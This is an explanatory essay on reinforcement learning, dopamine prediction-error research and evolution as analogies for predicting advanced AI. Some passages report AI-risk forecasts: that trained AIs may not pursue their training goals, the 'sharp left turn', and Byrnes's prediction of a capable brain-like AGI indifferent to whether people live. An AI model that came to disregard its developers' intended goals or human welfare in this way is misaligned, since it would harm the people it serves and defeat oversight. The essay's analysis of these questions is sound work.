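# Brains, evolution and reinforcement-learning AI: what the analogies can and cannot predict

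## Reward learning in machines, in a lifetime and in evolution

People who try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave often reason from two natural cases, the human brain and biological evolution. The brain learns within a lifetime, partly from internal reward signals. Evolution selected human ancestors for reproductive success and produced people who mostly pursue other things. Both cases look relevant because engineers also build AI by repeatedly adjusting a system according to a score. But the two cases support different forecasts, and much of the disagreement is about which natural process corresponds to which part of the engineering. Most of the vocabulary for the comparison comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can improve by trial and error when the feedback is only a number.

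### Reward, value and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent, meaning whatever makes the decisions, interacts repeatedly with an environment. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a number r, the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward the agent receives and when. In a chess program, it might be one line of code that gives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The policy, written π, is the agent's mapping from states to actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto distinguish the field from supervised learning because the learner is not shown the correct action and must find out which actions bring reward by trying them.

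Rewards often come late. A chess player can lose the game with one move and not be checkmated until thirty moves afterwards. Most methods therefore work with the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) is the agent's average return from state s if it follows its policy. In an example from Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the task. Its discounted return is 0.86 if it finishes in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting slightly favors finishing sooner. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

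An agent can improve its value estimates without waiting for the end of the game, by comparing each estimate with the one it makes a moment later. Suppose it moves from state s to state s′ and collects reward r on the way. Before the move it expected V(s). After the move its best guess is r + γV(s′). The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes this quantity as "how much better or worse a transition went than expected". The learning rule then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

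For example, suppose a robot crosses rooms A, B and C in order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. Every value starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half of δ. On the first crossing, only the exit from C produces an error: δ is 1, and V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second crossing, the step from B into C also produces an error, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although no reward arrives there, and V(B) rises to 0.225. On the third crossing, the error reaches A. After many crossings, the values settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and every δ is zero because the estimates already account for the reward. If the robot then leaves C without receiving the reward, δ is −1. Some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that resembles δ, which is a large part of why neuroscience is relevant to this subject.

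### From errors to behaviour

Knowing how good each state is does not yet tell an agent how to act. Policy-gradient methods work on the policy directly. The agent tries something, sees what return follows, and changes its parameters θ according to a rule whose simplest form is

θ ← θ + α(G − b) ∇log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. The step size α is small, and the baseline b is roughly the expected return. An action that led to a higher return than b becomes more probable in similar situations, and one that led to a lower return becomes less probable. The estimates are noisy, as Murphy points out, and learning can be slow. An actor-critic method reduces the noise by learning a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor) and using the value function as the baseline. In many versions, the TD error replaces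 G − b.

Reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier on the change to the parameters, and the network need not receive it as an input. When Sutton and Barto write that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximize total reward, they are defining the problem the algorithm is meant to solve. Whether a network trained this way has that objective itself is a separate, empirical question.

The formula also assigns credit crudely. When a single return comes at the end of a long string of actions, the update strengthens or weakens all of them together, good and bad alike. Working out which earlier thoughts, actions or parameters should change is called the credit assignment problem. A critic helps because its errors arise at particular steps, and running many trials helps too.

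The learning described so far is model-free, meaning that the agent learns which actions lead to reward without learning why. A model-based learner also learns how the world responds to its actions and uses that knowledge to plan. If a commuter's usual bridge closes, a model-free learner keeps driving to it until enough bad mornings have weakened the habit. A model-based learner who hears about the closure on the radio can work out another route before leaving the house. Model-based learning therefore tends to need less experience, but it takes more computation to build the model and plan with it. Many systems combine the two, much as a chess master senses that a move is right and then checks the possible replies.

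### How developers train a language model

A language model, such as the kind behind chatbots, is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The text contains the right answer at every position, so the network doesn't learn by trial and error as it would in reinforcement learning. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Given an instruction, it may continue the text instead of doing what was asked. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a small open model.

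Developers deal with that through instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect pairs of a user's instruction and a suitable response and train the model to produce the response. Many now add another stage before instruction tuning, called "mid-training". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as training on 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code, to prepare the model for later reinforcement learning.

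Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's preferences as the source of reward. The language model writes several responses to the same request, and people rank them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A policy-gradient method adjusts the language model, using the reward model's output as the reward. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to what it was at the start of this stage, because a model that drifts too far can find responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies usually repeat this sequence, revising the preference data and the reward models. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

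In mathematics and programming, the reward can often come from a more direct source, a program that checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. An early public example was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers started from a base model, let it write out its reasoning at any length, and rewarded only the outcome. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who train models for reasoning and agent work now often skip preference tuning and go from instruction tuning to rewards of this kind.

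In the terms of the earlier sections, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action. Reward is zero until the last token. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has no critic and instead compares the model's answers with one another. The model answers the same question perhaps eight times, and the algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score, including the tokens of a false start that the model later corrected, so the algorithm does almost no credit assignment within an answer. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

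*What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes now and then. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports an experiment, OctoThinker, that is consistent with this. The same GRPO recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen, a model family whose earlier training included a lot of worked reasoning, but failed on Llama, whose earlier training did not. Murphy describes a similar view as the general consensus about DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its base model had probably seen examples of self-checking in its training text, although the habit seemed at first to come from reward alone. So a language model's behaviour has at least two sources, prediction of human text and reward, and an analogy that mentions only reward describes part of the process.

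### Natural selection as a search

With care, natural selection can also be described as a search guided by a score. Mutation and recombination produce new genomes, each genome helps to build an organism, and the genomes whose organisms leave more descendants become more common. Over many generations, this process has produced genomes that build eyes, wings and brains. No one directs it, and it has no foresight. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post by a critic of the evolution analogy, rightly warns that evolution is not a person and has no goals. Saying that evolution "selected for" something is shorthand for a statement about which variants spread.

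Computer scientists have copied evolution in algorithms, and Sutton and Barto describe how these methods differ from learning. An evolutionary method runs many fixed policies, each for a long time, keeps those that collected the most reward, and varies them randomly for the next round. It selects policies only by their total reward, without using information about which states an individual passed through or which actions it chose. A TD learner, by contrast, can correct itself at every step.

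The score in the biological case is inclusive genetic fitness: an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. Counting children alone would leave it a puzzle why a worker bee labours for a queen's offspring and has few or none of her own. The biologist W. D. Hamilton resolved the puzzle in 1964 by weighting an animal's effect on each relative's reproduction by how closely the two are related. A gene for helping can spread when

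r × b > c

where r is the relatedness (one half for full siblings, one eighth for first cousins; this r has nothing to do with reward), b is the number of extra offspring that the relative gains, and c is the number that the helper gives up. An animal that forgoes one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more comes out ahead, since ½ × 3 is more than 1.

Biologists compute this quantity from outside; nothing in an animal's body calculates it or receives it as a signal. The genome builds a brain with its own learning rules and its own reward function, in which sugar, warmth and company count as good and injury as bad. The brain then learns from these signals for decades. Nature thus has two nested processes of improvement: selection, which changes genomes over thousands of generations, and learning, which changes connections between neurons within one life.

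### Two ways to line up nature and engineering

AI development also has two layers. People write and revise a training program, and the program adjusts a network's parameters. It is hard to say which layer corresponds to evolution and which to learning within a lifetime.

| In nature | If evolution is like training | If a lifetime is like training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers designing the program |
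| The genome | The parameters that training adjusts | The program code, including the learning rule and reward function |
| A lifetime of learning | What the trained model does in use | Training |
| The adult person | The trained model | The trained model |

The middle column underlies most warnings drawn from evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* reduces it to a short argument, which it then attacks: evolution corresponds to the loss function, the score that training reduces; people do not care about doing well by evolution's score; so AIs will not care about doing well by theirs. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope, another critic, traces a different forecast to the same column. This forecast is that training will produce something inside the AI that gains abilities much faster than training itself adds them, as human culture outpaced genetic change.

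The right-hand column comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) compares a human to a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code for training and running the player, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained player. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution.

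Both columns end with the same trained model, so it is easy to confuse them in the middle of an argument. They differ in what corresponds to the score used in training. In the middle column it is inclusive genetic fitness, which no brain ever receives, and in the right-hand column it is the brain's own reward signal, which shapes a person from birth. The observation that people use contraception concerns fitness, so it bears on AI training through the middle column. The relevant evidence for the right-hand column would be how people come to feel about the things their own brains reward.

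### What an analogy can establish

An analogy can at least prove that something is possible. One example is enough, provided it really is a case of the general claim. Human brains prove that a physical system can learn physics from a few decades of experience. Human evolution proves that a search that selects for one result can produce a creature that pursues others. These proofs don't require AI to resemble people in any other way, but they also don't show how often such things happen or whether they will happen in a neural network.

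An analogy can also suggest a hypothesis that someone then tests. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha describes how a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing new compounds against spasms in 1934. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain as morphine does, and trials on animals and then on people showed that it did. The resemblance gave him a reason to test the idea, but the evidence for it came from the trials. Other resemblances have misled researchers for years. Nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks and looked for musical harmonics in the lines of light that atoms give off. Quantum theory later explained those lines in an entirely different way.

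People usually use analogies with the brain and evolution to predict things about AI that can't yet be tested, and this use of an analogy needs the most support. Some analogies have that support. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a twisted beam from the flow of water through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Nobody has such equations for brains, species and AI systems, so predictions about AI based on brains or evolution must rest on weaker grounds.

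An analogy needs more than a count of resemblances to support a prediction. In an example Bartha takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. But the fact that swans of one colour gather in flocks gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to cluster. A closer resemblance can even make a prediction less likely to be right. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there might be life on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so life was more likely on the ancient planet.

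In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out an analogy in two columns, much like the table above. The rows show the similarities between the two cases, and each column shows how the known features of one case relate, above all causally, to the feature in question. Hesse held that a sound argument needs observable similarities, a causal link in the known case between those similarities and the feature to be inferred, and no known difference in anything essential. Bartha thinks this is too strict in places. Benjamin Franklin, for example, listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and inferred a thirteenth, attraction to metal points, without knowing how any of the twelve caused it. Bartha's own account keeps two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the predicted one in the known case, and there must be reason to think that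 the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

One forecast is that an AI will not pursue what its developers trained it on, because people do not pursue genetic fitness. To meet the first condition, this forecast must explain why people turned out that way. If the cause is common to any search by score, AI training shares it and the forecast has real support. If the cause is that selection could affect behaviour only through the genome and could never correct a particular act, the analogy fails because AI training can correct particular acts, and listing more resemblances would not help.

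## Dopamine as a prediction error: how close the match is

Dopamine is a chemical messenger. The neurons that release it are in a few small clusters in the midbrain, and their fibres reach much of the brain. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that many of these neurons fire in a pattern that nearly matches the TD error. Experiments over the thirty years since have confirmed parts of this finding and cast doubt on others.

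### From rats to computers and back

The idea began with experiments on animals. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin showed that pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough to make a rat learn. If a light already predicts food reliably and an experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, however often the pair comes before food. Psychologists call this blocking. It happens because the rat already expects the food when it sees the light, so the food is no surprise and the rat has nothing to learn from it.

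Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into an equation in 1972. In simplified form, each cue present on a trial changes its strength V by

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

where α is a learning rate, λ is the size of the reward and ΣV adds up the predictions of all the cues present. If the light has a strength of 1, the sound 0 and the food is worth 1, the bracket comes to 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the sound stays at 0. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, point out that the equation has no notion of time within a trial. It also can't explain why a cue gains strength when it comes before another cue that the animal already knows.

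Sutton and Barto's TD learning, from the 1980s, dealt with both problems by comparing predictions from one moment to the next. Engineers used it to train a backgammon program that played at master level, and Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) applied it to recordings from monkeys. The match with dopamine is less of a coincidence than it may sound, because Sutton and Barto had drawn on data about animal learning, though not on recordings from dopamine neurons.

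### The error moves from the juice to the cue

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice, worth 1, follows two seconds later. The wait consists of two one-second states, "light just on" and "juice due", which both start with a value of 0. The learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1, so delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward. The value of the time before the light stays at about 0 because the light could be a long time away.

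An error can then occur at three moments. When the light comes on, the error is the value of "light just on" minus 0. Halfway through the wait, it is the value of "juice due" minus the value of "light just on". When the juice arrives, it is 1 minus the value of "juice due". Half of each error is then added to the value of the state the animal has just left.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error halfway | Error at the juice |
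|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 1, so training changes when the surprise comes but not the total. The surprise can't move earlier than the light, because nothing predicts the light.

If no juice comes on trial 11, the light still produces an error of 0.99. Two seconds later the animal expects 1 and gets 0, so the error is about −1. The value of "juice due" drops to about 0.5, and over more trials without juice, the values gradually fall toward zero.

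### The monkey recordings

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this theory with recordings that Schultz's group had made from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons responded to the light instead of the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its usual rate at the time the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

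Those three results match the first and last rows of the table and the withheld drop. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons behaved this way. They responded similarly to juice and to a small piece of apple, but did not fire the same bursts after a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth. So the signal resembled a single number for how much better or worse things had gone than expected, with no detail about what had happened.

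One observation in the paper's notes doesn't fit the worked example. When the juice came half a second early, the neurons fired at the early juice, as predicted, but their firing didn't dip at the usual time. The example predicts a dip because its "juice due" state keeps a value of 1 whether or not the monkey has already drunk. A model can avoid this if the early juice moves the animal into a different state, "juice received". The theory's predictions therefore depend on which states the animal's brain distinguishes, which nobody can observe directly. Much of the later dispute is about which states to assume.

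The basic pattern has appeared again in other species, with other tasks and with other ways of measuring dopamine. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which the responses of monkey dopamine neurons closely followed the rise and fall of the calculated TD error. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, extended the finding to healthy people by measuring dopamine in the lining of the nose. As people learned, the dopamine peak shifted from the reward to the cue, whether the reward was a drink or money. Dips are harder to measure than bursts because, as Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) pointed out in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing has much more room to rise than to fall.

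### Making the neurons fire

Researchers can use optogenetics to test whether the bursts cause learning or merely accompany it, which recordings can't show. They give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on with laser light sent through a thin optical fibre.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, prevented Kamin's blocking by stimulating dopamine neurons. Their rats first learned that they could get sugar water at a port during a certain sound. In the second stage, a light accompanied the sound, and the sugar water was the same as before. Rats would normally learn little about the light, because the sound already predicted the sugar water. In one group, the experimenters stimulated the dopamine neurons for one second each time the sugar water arrived, so the neurons fired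 as they would for an unexpected reward.

When the light later came on by itself, the rats in this group spent more time at the port than two control groups. One control group lacked the gene, so the laser did not activate their neurons. The other had the gene and received the same stimulation, but between trials. The difference was clear on the first test trial but weaker when averaged over three. In a second experiment, plain water replaced the sugar. Control rats soon lost interest in the port, while rats whose dopamine neurons fired with each delivery of water kept visiting it. A day later, without any stimulation, these rats still reached the port faster than the controls. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, other groups have since found that briefly silencing the neurons works like a negative error.

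A burst of dopamine at the right moment can make a rat learn, but what the rat learns is less settled. In a model-free account, the burst adds value to whatever came before it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning about cues. The rats learned what came after each cue, even when it was only another cue with no value, but the cues themselves did not gain value.

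The neurons' responses also seem to draw on inferences. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which stimulus A was first followed by stimulus B without any reward, and B was later paired with a reward. Dopamine neurons then responded to A. A purely model-free learner would not predict a reward from A, because A had never been followed by one. Both findings suggest that dopamine is involved in learning a model of the world as well as in learning what leads to reward.

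### Many errors instead of one

The original theory treated dopamine as one number broadcast across the brain. More recent work has found that dopamine neurons vary a good deal, and some of this variety makes the match with AI closer. Dabney and colleagues (2020) took their idea from distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the whole range of possible rewards rather than just the average. A simple way to do this is to give each unit its own weighting of good and bad surprises.

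Suppose a cue brings 2 or 10 drops of juice with equal chance. A unit that learns equally from rewards above and below its prediction settles on 6, the average. One that learns three times as much from rewards above its prediction settles on 8, where 3 × (10 − 8) balances 8 − 2. One with the opposite weighting settles on 4. If 7 drops then arrive, the units predicting 4 and 6 signal a positive error, and the unit predicting 8 signals a negative one. Together, the three predictions carry information about the spread of rewards that an average alone cannot.

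Dopamine neurons in mice vary in this way. The main evidence, summarized in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, is that neurons differ in the reward size at which their response turns from negative to positive, and that this size correlates with how strongly each neuron weights better-than-expected rewards. Researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the whole set of neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found a similar pattern in part of monkeys' frontal cortex.

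Three papers in *Nature* in 2025 described other kinds of variety in dopamine signals. Masset and colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount the future at different rates. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already used a model made of many small learners, each with its own discount factor γ, to explain why animals' preference for earlier rewards doesn't follow a single exponential curve. Different rates can also help a brain work out when a reward will come. With γ at 0.9 and 0.5 per second, a reward of size R two seconds away is worth 0.81R to one learner and 0.25R to the other. The ratio, 3.24, depends only on the delay, so comparing the two values gives the delay, and then the reward's size. Sousa and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice, taken together, carry a map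 of future rewards by size and time.

The paper by Greenstreet and colleagues is harder to fit into the original theory. In their experiment, mice learned to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of one of the main targets of dopamine neurons, tracked how unexpected an action was in that situation, regardless of its value. This signal is a prediction error that doesn't involve reward, and it could build habits by strengthening whatever the animal usually does.

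What dopamine signals also varies between brain regions. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine at several sites at once during conditioning. It mostly reflected reward prediction error in the striatum and stimulus intensity in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala. Within the striatum, the match with TD is usually best in the nucleus accumbens. Even there, Iizuka, Yamaki and Shiramatsu found in *Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens Signals Salience of Auditory Deviance* that dopamine responded to sounds that broke a regular pattern, with no reward involved.

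Closer study has resolved some apparent mismatches between dopamine and prediction error. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in rats ramps up steadily as the animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error δ ought to be zero. But δ stays at zero only if value grows by the same factor, 1/γ, at every step. If value climbs more steeply than that near the goal, each step produces a positive error, and the errors grow. *The role of state uncertainty in the dynamics of dopamine* (Mikhael, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that sensory feedback during the approach can also produce ramps.

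### A rival account: looking back from the reward

A more serious challenge came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that animals don't learn by predicting forward from a cue. When something important happens, such as a reward, the animal looks back over its memory for what came before. Suppose a bell rings before every meal, but only one ring in ten leads to a meal. Looking forward, the bell is a poor guide, since a meal follows 10 percent of the time. Looking back, the bell preceded 100 percent of meals. The animal can get the first figure from the second with Bayes' rule:

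P(meal after bell) = P(bell before meal) × P(meal) / P(bell)

In this theory, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that the theory reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking. They then designed eleven tests for which ANCCR and TD make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice.

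In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse, though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. In another test, mice learned to expect sugar three seconds after a sound, and the researchers then increased the delay to nine seconds. The mice quickly adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the sound hardly changed. TD predicts a weaker response because the reward is further off. The researchers also looked for the halfway error in the table above, the bump that should travel backwards from the juice to the cue. They did not find it, although Amo and colleagues had reported one that same year.

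*The role of prospective contingency in the control of behavior and dopamine* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2024) replied with an experiment in which looking back from rewards to earlier cues gives the wrong prediction. Mice first learned that water followed odor A three times in four. One group then also got unannounced water at times when nothing used to happen. Another group got the same extra water, but a different odor announced it. Odor A now came before half of all rewards in both groups, so a learner that only looked back should change its response to A equally in both. Instead, licking and dopamine responses to A fell in the first group and held steady in the second.

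TD explains this result through the error at odor A, which is γ times the value just after the odor minus the value just before it. Unannounced water makes the time before A more valuable, because a drop could come at any moment, so the error at A is smaller. Announced water doesn't change the value of that waiting time. But this explanation works only if the model represents the time between trials in a suitable way. A version that leaves this time out predicts no change in either group, and a version that treats it as a long chain of moments predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues found that neural networks trained by TD developed a suitable representation without anyone building it in.

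A commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the result as support for TD. Jeong and colleagues had already objected to defending TD in this way, arguing that it becomes impossible to refute if modellers may choose any set of states. The objection has some force, but it is weaker if the states emerge from training rather than being chosen by the modeller.

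Another defence of TD, in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, relies on an experiment that depends less on the choice of states. The essay writer's own group put mice in virtual reality and suddenly teleported them closer to a reward or further away. Dopamine briefly jumped or dropped, as it should if it follows moment-to-moment changes in value. According to the essay, ANCCR doesn't reproduce this, and it needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a more likely reward fails to come.

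The laboratory behind ANCCR has since produced two results that standard TD does not easily explain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar after a tone, with either one minute or ten minutes between trials. The one-minute group needed 94 trials to learn, and the ten-minute group needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, even though the ten-minute group had about a tenth as many trials. The worked example assumed a learning rate of 0.5. A modeller could adjust that rate to fit these mice, but the TD rule doesn't explain why it should rise in proportion to the time between rewards.

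The other result concerns forgetting. An animal stops responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward, but it relearns the cue quickly when the rewards return, so some memory must survive. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, asked what would erase that memory. On their theory, the animal revises it only when a reward arrives, so rewards without the cue should erase it. Mice that had stopped responding to one tone then spent several days getting sugar after a different tone. When the first tone began to bring sugar again, they relearned it markedly more slowly than the second. In a related version of the experiment, the researchers suppressed dopamine at the moment of reward, and the old memory survived. Prediction-error theories often add that an animal stores the old and new lessons under separate hidden contexts, but models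 with this addition did not predict the full set of results.

Neither account fits all the results. The teleport results and Qian's experiment are hard to reconcile with ANCCR as it stands, and the spacing result is hard to reconcile with the textbook version of TD. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the TD account considerably or to abandon it. They note that several newer proposals keep the prediction error but extend it to things other than reward.

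### Wanting and liking

In the recordings, a monkey's dopamine neurons show no burst when it gets juice it fully expected, though it still drinks the juice. This is evidence against the idea, common in popular accounts, that dopamine is the pleasure chemical. The psychologist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating two things that the word "reward" covers, liking (the pleasure of getting something) and wanting (the pull that makes an animal go after it).

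Berridge measured liking by facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When he and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without help. But when sugar water ran into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. Mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine in the brain ran faster towards a sweet treat than normal mice did, but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Opium-like drugs do increase the signs of liking when they act on certain small spots in the brain.

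The optogenetic studies agree with this. To check whether their stimulation might simply have made the sugar more appealing, Steinberg and colleagues paired the stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, and the rats' preference didn't change. In the 2026 study of forgetting, suppressing dopamine at the moment of reward did not stop mice from drinking the sugar.

Wanting also depends on more than stored value. Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to put the rats into a state of salt deficiency for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though they had never tasted the salt as something good. A model-free TD learner would still have a bad value stored for the lever and would need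 new trials to revise it. Dopamine may contribute to this immediate wanting as well as to learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* found that when extra rewards made a cue less informative, the licking of mice followed their dopamine responses to the cue more closely than it followed the cue's calculated value.

Reward in reinforcement learning, by contrast, need not involve pleasure, and it affects a system's behaviour only after training has changed the parameters.

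### What the match means for AI

Many dopamine neurons in the pathway to the striatum respond to the difference between what happens and what the animal expected. This is the best-supported part of the match at the level of the algorithm, meaning the rule by which experience changes predictions. The signal moves to the earliest reliable cue, tracks sudden changes in expected value, and can cause learning when researchers produce it artificially. Evidence has counted against the claims that it is a single number, that it always concerns reward, and that it trains only a model-free system. It is still unknown whether the brain computes it by the TD rule or by some process that usually gives the same answer.

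The comparison also fits some AI systems better than others. Actor-critic programs compute a TD error explicitly, while GRPO, which has no critic, produces no moment-by-moment error to compare with dopamine.

Even if an AI learned by exactly the rule the brain uses, the rule would not specify the reward r. In animals, brain circuits that evolution shaped set the reward for things like sugar and warmth. In engineered systems, as Schultz and colleagues remarked in 1997, rewards and punishments are "determined by design goals". Two machines with the same learning rule, one rewarded for clean floors and the other for sales, would learn to do very different things.

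As Kamin's rats show, to predict what a trained system will pursue, one would have to know what it met during training, and in what order, as well as its learning rule and reward. If two rats both get food after a light and a sound together, but one has already learned that the light predicts food and the other that the sound does, the first responds to the light and largely ignores the sound, and the second does the reverse. They respond differently even though they have the same learning rule, the same reward and, by the end, the same cues.

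## Two brain subsystems and what they suggest about future AI

Steven Byrnes places the brain's reward function mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, comparatively small structures at the base of the brain that also manage things like breathing and body temperature. He bases a forecast about AI on this idea in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026.

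The forecast is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do everything that people and human societies do, including inventing a language or a science from scratch. A brain-like AGI would do this using the same principles of learning and thinking as the human brain. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that it would not have to simulate neurons, copy a particular person or have human drives. Byrnes predicts that, without some new idea, such an AGI will be very capable and won't care whether people live or die.

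### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain by whether its parts are useful before they have learned anything. He argues that the cortex (the folded outer layer), striatum and cerebellum at first produce random outputs, like an untrained neural network, and become useful only as the animal learns. He groups these with the hippocampus and amygdala as the learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. The cortex and striatum account for about 80 percent and the cerebellum for another 10. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and he calls it the steering subsystem.

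Even in a brain that learns from scratch, the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns. The lessons can also come from within the brain. Byrnes imagines a bird that innately recognizes a good song but doesn't innately know how to sing one. It could learn to sing by trial and error, and people would rightly call its song instinctive. The steering subsystem can also change with experience, but only in small, specific ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus in effect counts the fights a mouse has won and makes it more aggressive as the count rises.

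In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the lines in a tax program that attach certain forms to every return from California. It consists of many specific rules, such as producing goose bumps when the body is cold. If an animal is short of food, the steering subsystem makes it hungry, lowers its fertility and starts rewarding the cortex for finding food. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in much the same way, but the squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts and the person for gaining status. Byrnes admits this is oversimplified. He calls each component of the reward function an innate drive.

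As evidence for the division, Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, which concludes that the cortex does not control a newborn's eye, head and limb movements and only gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. He also points out that the areas of the cortex have a similar structure, although one handles vision and another language. This would make sense if they all ran much the same learning algorithm on different inputs. His evidence also includes the cerebellum, where about 50 billion granule cells seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale. If they do, the neurons that receive their signals must learn how to use them.

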